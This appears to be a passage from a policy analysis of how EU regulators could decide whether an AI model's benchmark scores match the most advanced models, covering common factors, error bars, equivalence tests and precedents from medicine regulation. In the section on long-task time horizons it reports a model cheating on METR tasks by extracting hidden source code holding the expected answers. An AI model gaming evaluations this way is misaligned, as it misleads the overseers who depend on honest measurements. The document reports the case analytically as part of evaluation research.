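Combining scores into one number makes most sense if one underlying ability drives most of them. Researchers agree that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, but disagree about how much of the variation a single component explains. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used newer and more varied tests, found about half.

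Earlier studies also disagreed about how many factors explain benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac found that one factor explained about 66% of the variance among 591 models. Burnell and others found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ruan and others, whose paper the JRC proposal builds on, needed three components to explain 97%. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between Burnell's result and Ilić's to test sets too narrow to cover the relevant abilities. The March 2026 analysis of 156 models similarly concludes from its 75% figure that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

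Part of the common factor is progress over time. A 2025 model beats a 2020 model at nearly everything, so a table that contains both will show a strong common factor even if models from the same year differ in their strengths. When Krakauer removed the time trend, his figure fell from 90% to 77%. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures.

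Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. A provider could argue from this that the JRC score repeats the compute presumption. The objection is limited, because the score comes from test results, and a large model that performs badly would still get a low score.

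The common factor seems weaker among the leading models, which matter most for parity. Krakauer's figure on four benchmarks was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later group had just four models, as he acknowledges, so this is only a hint. In the JRC table, the rank correlation between MMLU-Pro and MATH level 5 is also lower among the top nine models (about 0.50) than across all 33 (about 0.69), though nine is a small number too.

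There is also direct evidence that models specialise. After removing the main component, Epoch AI found a second one, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored higher on it did relatively better on computer-use and other agent tasks and relatively worse on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a creativity factor across 83 models that remains after controlling for reasoning ability. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that the ability of the three models it tested varied sharply between scientific domains.

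*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the rival structures on more than 4,000 open models. It tested how well each structure predicted answers left out of the fitting, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One general factor scored 0.90. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark scored 0.95. Separate, unrelated factors also scored 0.95, but they described the correlations between answers worse. The best account is therefore a general ability plus specific ones. This may not hold for commercial frontier models, because the sample consists of open models, many of them variants of a few originals.

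The negative correlations Krakauer found between tests of reasoning and tests of execution do not show that models specialise by trading one skill for another, although he reads them that way. They appeared after he removed the general component, which was nearly an equal-weighted average of the five scores. Subtracting such an average leaves remainders that sum to roughly zero, and five such remainders have an average correlation of about −0.25 by arithmetic alone. His average was −0.24. His two clusters of tests may still be real.

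Epoch AI's essay describes two possible explanations of the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves everything at once. In a "contingent" world, developers improve many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters for judging parity. An assessor in the deep world could test a few domains and infer the rest, whereas in the contingent world a high average would be poor evidence about any domain outside the test set, such as offensive cyber skills. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view, but calls its evidence weak.

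### When strength in one domain offsets weakness in another

The JRC formula lets high scores on some tests make up for very low scores on others. A model that scored zero in programming and 77% on each of the other three tests would get 1.04, above GPT-4o's line. The Commission would then have found that the model's capabilities match those of a leading model.

Offsetting can also hide the ability that most justifies regulation. A model could match GPT-4o except that it scores 100% in programming, instead of GPT-4o's 90.2%, and six points lower in graduate-level science. The programming gain would add 0.19 to its total, but the science shortfall would cancel it, so the provider could truthfully report that the model falls below the line.

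A combined score also makes the finding less useful. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to the high-impact capabilities, so the Commission and the provider both need to know which capabilities those are. They can't learn that from "1.04 against 0.99", and the provider can't dispute a specific claim or tell whether to look first at biology, software security or something else. The provider could do both if the decision listed the domains in which the model had matched the leaders, with the tests behind each.

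A single score is more legally predictable than a count of domains, because a provider can work out its position from four numbers and one unusual result is less likely to decide the case. It also gives the overall ranking that the words "most advanced" call for. Where the evidence for a general factor is good enough, the sensible approach is to use an overall index to decide which models are at the frontier, and then compare the candidate with them domain by domain. Mistral Large's eight-point lead over GPT-4o would then count as a match in mathematics only, and the official would have to decide whether that was enough.

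## How large the errors in capability scores are

Mistral Large fell 0.05 short of the threshold set by GPT-4o, on a scale where one GPQA Diamond question is worth 0.017. Whether such a small gap is meaningful depends on how much the scores would change if someone repeated the test with the same questions or with new ones. The scores have several sources of error, and more testing reduces only some of them.

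| Source of error | Example | Do more questions reduce it? | Do more runs reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | The test happens to favour a subject the model knows well | Yes | No |
| Luck in the answers | The model solves a problem once and fails it the next time | Yes | Yes |
| Harness and grader | A token limit cuts answers off, or a judge marks strictly | No | Only if the setup varies between runs |
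| Scoring rule | A solution that exploits a bug counts as a success | No | No |

The reference model's score contains all of these errors too.

### From a score to an interval

The standard error of a score on right-or-wrong questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share answered correctly and n is the number of questions. It measures how far the score typically falls from the model's true score, meaning the one it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. GPT-4o answered 87 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly, or 43.9%, so the standard error is √(0.439 × 0.561 ÷ 198), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 37.0% to 50.9%. Intervals built this way should contain the true score about 95% of the time.

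*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out this approach for language models and recommended reporting the standard error beside every score. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. The standard error from a single run therefore reflects both the choice of questions and random variation in the model's answers.

The formula is less reliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores and found that nominal 95% intervals for 100-question tests contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst near the maximum score, where the leading models now are. If a model solves all 50 tasks in the small version of SWE-bench Verified, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend,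 runs from 93% to 100%.

### Questions that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but many are not, because some tests ask several questions about one passage or include many variants of one problem. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

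*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a ρ, the correlation between results on variants of the same problem, of 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites grade-school arithmetic problems with new names and numbers. A test made of ten variants of each of ten problems therefore has a standard error about 2.8 times as large as the simple formula gives by treating every question as independent, and its 100 questions give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, but raised it by only 10% on another, RACE-H.

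Grouping matters less for the 12 software projects behind SWE-bench Verified, where Qiu found a typical ρ of 0.034 across 129 public submissions. The small number of tasks matters more. A submission's score on 40 random tasks typically differed from its score on all 500 by 7.1 points. For the 50-task subset in the JRC proposal, that implies an error of about 6.3 points, or a 95% interval of roughly 12 points either way. Taking the 40 tasks from only two projects raised the error to 9.0 points, while taking five from each of eight projects made it slightly smaller than with random selection. A regulator that fixes a list of 50 tasks should therefore draw them from many projects.

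### Two models on the same questions

If two laboratories test two models separately, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If each model's standard error is 3.5 points, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. If both models answer the same questions, an easy set raises both scores, so some of the error cancels. The standard error becomes √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B), where r is the correlation between the two models' question-by-question results.

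An assessor can get the same answer by looking only at the questions on which the models disagree. GPT-4o got 87 GPQA Diamond questions right and Mistral Large got 83. If GPT-4o alone solved 20 questions and Mistral Large alone solved 16, the standard error of the 2.0-point difference is about √36 ÷ 198, or 3.0 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions was about the same as that of one model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores across questions. The paper also calculates that, for models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, the smallest difference distinguishable from chance is 11 points if the two models' scores are treated as independent, 8 points if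 they are compared question by question, and 2 to 4 points if the assessor also averages many answers to each question.

This reduction in error requires the reference model's result on every question, but most published scores are only totals. A contesting provider that copies a rival's score from a launch announcement is therefore left with the larger error. It can avoid this by accessing the rival's model as an ordinary customer and running the test itself.

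### The error in the JRC score

The JRC score is a weighted sum of four results, so its standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared weighted errors. For GPT-4o, the simple formula gives:

| Benchmark | Questions | Score (%) | Standard error (points) | Weight | Weighted error | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,000 | 73.5 | 0.4 | 2.60 | 0.010 | 0.7 |
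| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 43.9 | 3.5 | 3.27 | 0.115 | 80.5 |
| MATH level 5 | 1,324 | 47.6 | 1.4 | 2.30 | 0.032 | 6.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.2 | 2.3 | 1.98 | 0.046 | 12.8 |
| JRC score | | 0.99 | | | 0.129 | 100 |

The 95% interval around GPT-4o's score of 0.99 runs from 0.74 to 1.24. It includes Qwen2.5-72B (1.11), Mistral Large (0.94) and GPT-4o mini (0.80), and Amazon's Nova Pro (0.739) is just outside. By Wang's rule of thumb, an interval of this width also works for comparing models question by question, so the test does not distinguish those three models from GPT-4o. If the scores came from separate tests, the interval for a difference would widen to 0.36 either way and also include Nova Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. If Mistral Large's true score is 0.05 lower than GPT-4o's, it would still outscore GPT-4o on about a third of new question sets.

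GPQA Diamond accounts for four-fifths of the variance because it has few questions and the largest weight. More precision on the other benchmarks would reduce the total error very little. Cutting MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to 1,000 would raise it only from 0.129 to 0.133, while a 1,000-question version of GPQA Diamond would lower it to about 0.077.

Averaging three runs, as the JRC protocol mostly requires, would reduce the error somewhat, but the scores in Hobbhahn and colleagues' table seem to come from single runs. All 31 GPQA Diamond scores that do not look like estimates match a whole number of correct answers out of 198, and averages of three runs would often fall between whole numbers.

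The 0.99 threshold is itself a noisy measurement. One standard error on GPQA Diamond is seven questions. If GPT-4o had got seven fewer right, the threshold would have been 0.88 and Mistral Large would have passed. With seven more, it would have been 1.109, just above Qwen2.5-72B's 1.108. A regulator that writes 0.99 into its guidance would hold every later candidate to a number that depends partly on chance in one GPT-4o run.

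Taking the best recorded score on each benchmark as the frontier biases the estimate upward, because the top-scoring model tends to have been lucky as well as good. Suppose five equally capable models take a test with a standard error of 3.5 points, and half of the error variance is common to all five because they answer the same questions. The best of the five scores will be about 2.9 points above the models' true level on average. Retesting the top-scoring model removes the bias, provided the assessor uses the new score even if it is lower.

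### Whether the choice of questions counts

Under the present text, the assessor should count both the error from the choice of questions and the error from luck in the answers, because Article 3(64) compares capabilities and 198 science questions are only a sample of the evidence about a model's ability in science. A provider or the Commission might object that the choice of questions is not an error if the regulator has named the benchmark. Wang accepts this for tests such as a driving theory exam with published questions, where the aim is to know those particular answers. It would also be true if a delegated act set a pass mark on a fixed list of questions, and luck in the answers would then be the only random error left.

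Even if we counted only the randomness in the models' answers, Mistral Large would still be too close to GPT-4o to separate. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. For the typical model, this randomness made up about a quarter of the variance of a single run's score. If the same share applies to the JRC score, the interval for a difference between two models is about ±0.18. Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B are both within that distance of GPT-4o, while GPT-4o mini, 0.195 behind, is just outside it. The true share may be larger, because Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and the JRC protocol uses 1.

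### What repeated runs can do

Repeating the test did little to make single scores more precise in that study. The models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the typical model and by 23% at most. After Zhou and colleagues accounted for the choice of problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard had scores too close to rank.

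They also warn against treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results. The resulting confidence interval is about half the correct width for a claim about new problems and about twice the correct width for a claim about those 99.

Wang found that averaging repeated answers makes comparisons much more precise. This can be consistent with the result above, because comparing two models on the same questions already removes most of the error from the choice of questions, so luck in the answers makes up more of what remains. Suppose the variance from luck is 0.34 times the variance between questions, the median in Zhou's data, and the same questions tend to be hard for both models, with a correlation of 0.8. Using five runs instead of one then narrows the interval for a single score by 11% and the interval for the difference by 30%. Extra runs are therefore worthwhile mainly when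 an assessor has question-level results for both models.

Miller gives an example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. With one answer sampled per question, the smallest gap between two models that the test will detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points. Sampling ten answers per question lowers it to 7.5 points. His calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but his own assumptions give 1/12, so the figures should be about 12.9 and 6.8. With either set of figures, the test will often miss a real gap of five points.

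Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick its most likely next word, but *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that results still varied between runs at that setting. Miller advises against setting it to zero because this can replace random variation in the answers to each question with larger variation between questions. If a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, at zero temperature it would always get the first right and the second wrong.

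### Harnesses, graders and settings

The JRC's error estimates are valid only if the test setup is sound and the same for every model. In the earlier examples, DeepSeek-R1's token limit and GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses shifted scores by tens of points, far beyond any of these intervals. Adding more questions narrows the intervals but doesn't correct errors caused by the setup.

Graders also add random error. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) repeated one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools, 23 times on the same 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. A language model grades this test and writes new marking criteria each time, so it may judge the same task by different standards in different runs.

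That spread is larger than luck in the answers alone should produce. If each task were either passed or failed, independently of the others, the standard deviation between runs on 95 fixed tasks could not exceed about 4.7 points. The excess may be chance, since 23 runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, or something, perhaps the marking criteria, may have raised or lowered many results together. The difference between two single runs of the same model would have a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, so a spurious lead of ten points would appear fairly often.

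Ratings based on competitions can vary even more. *When Elo Lies* (2026) ran models three times on the same eight contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1,832 in the first run, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third, while Kimi K2's stayed between 1,919 and 1,948. An assessor therefore cannot assume that one model's error bar applies to another.

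Confidence intervals usually leave out the error from prompt wording and the choice of judge, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026). Hardware can also shift scores. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) distinguishes noise on one configuration from differences between configurations, which repeated runs on a single setup cannot reveal.

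Someone who chooses the configuration after seeing the results can exploit this variation. *Hidden Measurement Error* cites a study by Baumann and others, which found that when researchers use language models to label data, a malicious analyst could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt. That percentage does not carry over to benchmark scoring, which is a different task, but a provider could similarly try ten reasonable prompts and submit the lowest score unless the regulator fixes the prompt in advance. The assessor can find out how much the setup matters by running a few different prompts and reporting the range.

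### Errors in measures of long tasks

The time horizon is much less certain than a percentage score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by the time human experts need to complete it. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task, timed people on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. For the strongest models, the horizon falls among the longest tasks, and the suite has few of these.

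| Model and treatment | Time horizon | Interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | 4.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 877 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given | |

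If Claude Mythos Preview were the reference, a candidate with half its estimated time horizon could still match it within the margin of error. METR gives no precise estimates for time horizons above 16 hours. The Decoder reported that METR thinks its tasks could still identify a much more capable model, but could not support exact comparisons at that level.

The three values for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same runs and differ in how cheating attempts are counted. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and excluding them removes data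 on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three values robust.

Changing the scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, while the sampling error under the normal rule spans a factor of eight. An assessor who compared Sol's 11.3 hours with Mythos Preview's 16 would probably conclude that Sol was behind, but one who used either of the other figures would conclude that it was far ahead. METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A better remedy is to close the loophole in the task and test the model again.

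Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. A correction that METR (2026) described in March lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. A candidate model's horizon calculated after the correction should not be compared with a reference model's horizon calculated before it.

### Scores forecast before training

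To make the forecast scores that the European Commission accepts as evidence, a provider would usually work up from smaller models:

1. Train a series of small models with the planned recipe and increasing amounts of compute.
2. Run the benchmark on each one.
3. Fit a curve of scores against the logarithm of compute. An S-shaped curve is best, because a percentage cannot exceed 100.
4. Read off the score at the compute planned for the large model.

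Small errors in measured scores grow when the scores are extrapolated to a larger model. Suppose a model trained with 10^23 operations scores 20% on GPQA Diamond and one trained with 10^24 scores 35%. The odds of a right answer rise from 0.25 to 0.54, a factor of about 2.2. If they rise by the same factor again, the odds at 10^25 operations are 1.16, which is a score of 54%. But each small model answered only 198 questions. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the forecast runs from about 37% to 70%, which would include the scores of both GPT-4o and OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini. Adding more models to the series or using the same questions throughout would narrow the interval.

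That interval also assumes that the curve keeps its shape. Hobbhahn and colleagues call predicting capability from scaling laws "still elusive", although they think benchmark results are a more robust guide to capability than compute or model size. David Owen of Epoch AI tested such extrapolations in 2024 across 11 model families. His forecasts of average scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, were off by about six points on average when he extrapolated to ten times more compute. His forecasts for individual tasks were off by 18 points on average.

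Six points is a large error for a parity decision. If a forecast were six points too low on all four JRC benchmarks, the combined score would be 0.61 too low. Seven other models in the JRC table are within 0.61 of GPT-4o. A forecast 18 points too low on GPQA Diamond alone would have almost the same effect. Nobody seems to have published a similar check of forecasts for recent frontier models on these four benchmarks.

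Forecasts of this kind can also miss gains that come after pre-training. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason at length, and it scored 71.7% on GPQA Diamond in the JRC table, compared with 43.9% for GPT-4o, released four months earlier. If a provider plans to use such training but extrapolates from small models without it, the forecast will leave out these gains.

The Commission should therefore ask for the forecast with an uncertainty interval, the fitted curve and the small models' scores. It could also ask how accurate the provider's forecasts for its previous models were. A provider whose past forecasts were off by two points deserves more trust than one that has never checked its forecasts against results.

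### Many benchmarks and spurious matches

Measurement error makes a rule that requires a match in only one domain even more lenient. Suppose a candidate is truly five points behind on every test, and the standard error of each difference is 3.5 points. It will match or beat the reference on any one test about 8% of the time. With ten tests and independent errors, the chance of at least one false match is 55%. The chance of at least two is 17%, and of at least three about 4%.

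Requiring several matches protects against luck only if the errors are independent. A test harness that suits the candidate model, or a token limit that cuts off the reference model's answers, can produce ten false matches at once. Running some of the tests with different software would help reveal such a fault.

An assessor checking whether a candidate exceeds the reference on at least one of several tests can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false finding by the number of tests. At a 5% risk, the candidate needs a lead of about 5.8 points on a single test. With ten tests, each gets a risk of 0.5%, and the required lead rises to about 9 points. The correction makes real leads harder to establish, which is another reason to choose a few good benchmarks in advance instead of collecting every available score.

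Luck can also hide a true match. If a candidate model is exactly as capable as the reference model and ties are rare, it scores at least as high on about half of the tests. It has a 1 in 16 chance of matching on all four JRC benchmarks and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching on all of ten benchmarks. Even a rule requiring only five matches out of ten would reject it 38% of the time.

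## How close is close enough: margins, burden of proof and precedents

An equally capable candidate can score below the reference by chance, so an assessor who counts every shortfall as a failure will reject some models that do match. To avoid this, the assessor needs a margin, which is the largest shortfall that still counts as a match, and a statistical test that uses it. The AI Act provides neither the margin nor the test.

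### Why "no significant difference" does not show a match

Two models don't necessarily match just because the difference between their scores is not statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would easily produce. On a small test, even a large gap can fail to be significant. Suppose the reference model solves 40 of the 50 tasks in the small version of SWE-bench Verified and the candidate solves 32. That 16-point gap is not significant at the usual 5% level, but a gap between 92% and 91% on MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions is. If every non-significant difference counted as a match, the models 16 points apart would match and the models one point apart would not.

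Treating the lack of a significant difference as evidence of similar performance is a common mistake. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) compared 18 models as graders of programming assignments and found significant differences in 146 of the 153 pairs. It took the lack of a significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 as a sign that they perform similarly. They may well do so, because the test was sensitive enough to separate most pairs. But the lack of significance does not show how far apart the three models could be, which a confidence interval for each difference would.

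A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, compared each model's scores on Korean and English versions of the same puzzles. Four models did detectably better in one language, but by at most 4.8 points, which was within the comparison's 10-point margin.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ by more than the margin and requires evidence against it. The standard method, two one-sided tests, works like this:

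1. Choose the margin before seeing the results.
2. Test whether the candidate's shortfall is smaller than the margin, accepting a 5% risk of a false positive.
3. Test whether the candidate's lead is smaller than the margin, at the same risk.
4. Declare the models equivalent only if both tests succeed.

The result is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin on both sides.

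"Match or exceed" does not need step 3. A candidate that beats the reference by 20 points would fail an equivalence test, yet it plainly has high-impact capabilities. Leaving out step 3 gives a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The candidate passes if

(candidate's score − reference's score) − 1.645 × SE > −margin

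where SE is the standard error of the difference. The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% lower bound, the worst result for the candidate that is still reasonably consistent with the data.

The test for "match" should allow some margin, although a provider could object that the Act mentions none and that "match" must therefore mean no shortfall at all. With a margin of zero, a candidate exactly as good as the reference would pass only 5% of the time, because it would have to beat the reference by a statistically significant amount. "Match" would then add almost nothing to "exceed". The Commission's phrase "amongst" the most advanced models also implies some tolerance, since models in a group are rarely identical. The provider would have a better argument for a small margin than for none.

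People who claim that two models are equivalent rarely state a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. No one making these claims had set a numerical margin in advance or released the question-by-question results that a reader would need to check them.

Singh also calculates how many questions such a check needs when both models answer the same ones. The number depends on the margin and on *d*, the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right:

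n = (2.49 ÷ margin)² × d

Compressed models and their originals typically disagree on 14% of MMLU questions. At that rate, a test with a margin of two points needs 2,164 questions, and a test with a margin of one point needs 8,656, because halving the margin quadruples the number. The formula assumes that the models are equally accurate, so the test needs more questions if one is worse by less than the margin.

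These figures give an 80% chance of passing each one-sided test, not both, as Singh claims. The chance of passing both is only about 60%, so a full equivalence test with a two-point margin would need about 3,000 questions to reach 80%. The figures are right for non-inferiority. If two leading models disagreed on 18% of questions, as in the earlier GPT-4o and Mistral Large example, a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin would need about 450 questions, more than the 198 in GPQA Diamond.

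### A worked example

Suppose the reference scores 80%, the candidate scores 78% and the margin is five points. Each model answers its own set of 500 independent questions. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 500 + 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.6 points

and the lower bound is −2 − 1.645 × 2.6, or about −6.2 points. The candidate could be more than five points worse, so the test does not show parity. The upper bound is about +2.2 points, so the test does not show that the candidate is worse by more than the margin either.

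With 2,000 questions each, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the lower bound rises to about −4.1. That is inside the margin, so the test shows parity, although neither score has changed.

Asking both models the same 500 questions could have the same effect. If the reference alone solves 35 of them and the candidate alone solves 25, the gap is still two points, but the lower bound is about −4.5, so the candidate passes. How much this helps depends on how often the models disagree. At the correlation Wang found typical for such comparisons, the bound would be almost exactly −5.0.

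A larger test is more likely to give a clear answer but does not guarantee one. If the candidate's true shortfall is two points, a test with 500 separate questions will show parity about 32% of the time, and one with 2,000 about 75% of the time.

### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

The 500-question test is inconclusive, so the party with the burden of proof loses. If the model used more than 10^25 operations, the provider must rebut the presumption, and it cannot do so with a result that is consistent with its model being two points better than the reference. If the model used less compute, there is no presumption and the Commission must make the case, but this result does not show parity.

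The table gives the candidate scores at which each side could prove its case, with the reference still at 80%.

| Outcome | 500 questions each | 2,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| Commission can show parity | 79.2% or more | 77.2% or more |
| Neither side can prove its case | Between 70.4% and 79.2% | Between 72.7% and 77.2% |
| Provider can show a shortfall beyond the margin | 70.4% or less | 72.7% or less |

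With 500 questions, the burden of proof decides the result across a range of almost nine points. Two models that both scored 75% would be classified differently if one had been trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and the other with 0.9 × 10^25. Some of this is intended, because the Act's presumption exists to settle doubtful cases, but a larger test would leave fewer of them. The rule also gives whoever bears the burden a reason to pay for more questions, and the other side a reason to accept a small test.

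The 95% level is a scientific convention that a legal authority need not adopt. If we know nothing else about the two models, the 500-question result implies about an 88% chance that the true shortfall is less than five points. The Commission would therefore meet a "more likely than not" standard, though it is unclear how much certainty the EU courts would expect. The Commission also need not base a designation on one test, because Annex XIII has other criteria.

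### What other regulators compare

Regulators of medicines, medical devices and crops have long had to decide whether a new product is close enough to an old one.

| Regime | What assessors compare | Margin | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic medicines | How much of the drug reaches the blood, and how high it peaks, against the original product | 80% to 125% of the original | Medicines regulators, in guidelines |
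| US 510(k) route for medical devices | Use, technology, safety and effectiveness, against a device already on the market | No number | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), case by case |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Technical, biological and clinical characteristics, against an existing device | No clinically significant difference in safety and performance | The manufacturer argues the case, and a certification body reviews it |
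| EU approval of genetically modified crops | Composition and growth, against conventional varieties | Calculated from the natural spread among those varieties | The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which sets the method |

The companies in these regimes usually want to show that their product is close to the old one, because this saves them trials or gets them to market. They therefore bear the burden of proving similarity, whereas a provider above the compute threshold that contests its classification has to prove dissimilarity.

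In a typical study of a generic medicine, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the generic and the original at different times. The whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' average absorption must lie between 80% and 125%, so a generic whose true average is 20% lower would almost always fail. In the 2,070 studies behind the generics that the FDA approved between 1996 and 2007, total absorption differed by about 3.6% on average.

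The FDA originally accepted a generic drug if the study found no significant difference and had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20%. This was close to the "no significant difference" mistake. A generic could also fail over a trivial difference if the study was very precise. Donald Schuirmann, an FDA statistician, showed in 1987 that two one-sided tests work better, and the agency adopted them.

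In 2006 the FDA approved a 300 mg generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL based on a study of the 150 mg tablet. Patients complained, the agency had the larger tablet tested, and in 2012 it concluded that the generic was not equivalent to Wellbutrin XL. The margin was sound, but nobody had tested the 300 mg tablet before approval. A provider that forecasts a large model's scores by extrapolating from small models takes the same risk.

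The 80% rule also shows that a margin depends on its scale. The table gives the lowest score that would count as a match under three possible rules.

| Reference score (%) | Five points below | 80% of the score | 80% of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 80 | 75 | 64 | 76.2 |
| 98 | 93 | 78.4 | 97.5 |

Requiring 80% of the frontier model's score is extremely lenient on easy tests, and allowing a fixed margin of five points can halve the required score on very hard ones. A margin measured in odds is the most consistent across easy and hard tests, although flawed questions distort the odds when scores are near 100%.

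The FDA's 510(k) route lets a medical device reach the market by comparison with an older device, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL metal-on-metal hip in this way, and the company recalled it in 2010 after British registry data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. Researchers later traced its chain of comparisons through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of the early hips in the chain had left the market because they failed too often.

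The same drift could happen with AI models. With a margin of five points, a model that scores 75% matches a leader at 80%. If the 75% model then counts as one of the most advanced, a model at 70% matches it, and by the same step a model at 65% can qualify too. Assessors can prevent this by comparing every candidate only with the leading models, not with models that qualified by matching them.

The EU's rules for medical devices became stricter after similar problems. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with known design faults and found certification bodies willing to approve it. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 now requires a manufacturer that claims equivalence to a competitor's implant to have a contract for continuing access to the competitor's technical documentation. Few competitors would agree to that, so many manufacturers have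 to run their own clinical studies. A similar requirement for AI models would make rebuttal nearly impossible, because no leading developer would open its files to a rival that wants to avoid regulation.

### Whether the spread among leading models could set the margin

EFSA's method is attractive because nobody has to choose a numerical limit. Developers grow the modified crop at several sites beside its conventional counterpart and a range of commercial varieties that people have eaten safely for years. Statisticians then measure how much each nutrient or toxin varies among the commercial varieties and set the limits from that variation. The modified crop can differ from its counterpart and still pass if it stays within the normal range for the species.

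For AI models, the commercial varieties would be the most advanced models. The lowest score that counts as a match would be

average − t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the leading models' scores, *k* is their number, and *t* is a factor that is larger for small groups. This is a simplified version of EFSA's calculation. If three leaders score 80%, 78% and 76%, the average is 78%, *s* is 2, *t* is 2.92 and the floor is about 71%. With ten leaders and the same average and spread, *t* falls to 1.83 and the floor rises to about 74%.

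Basing the margin on the spread among the leading models' scores would give each benchmark its own margin. It would also suit uneven models such as GPT-6 Astra, which trailed rivals by about eight points on two tests but led elsewhere, because a large spread would produce a wide margin.

The main weakness is that the floor depends heavily on which models count as leaders. If the regulator adds a fourth model that scores 66%, the average falls to 75%, the spread triples and the floor drops by more than 12 points, from 71% to about 59%. Providers would therefore dispute marginal inclusions. EFSA largely avoids this problem because it selects varieties for their history of safe use, not for the characteristics that the test measures. The regulator could similarly choose the leaders with an overall index and measure the spread on different tests.

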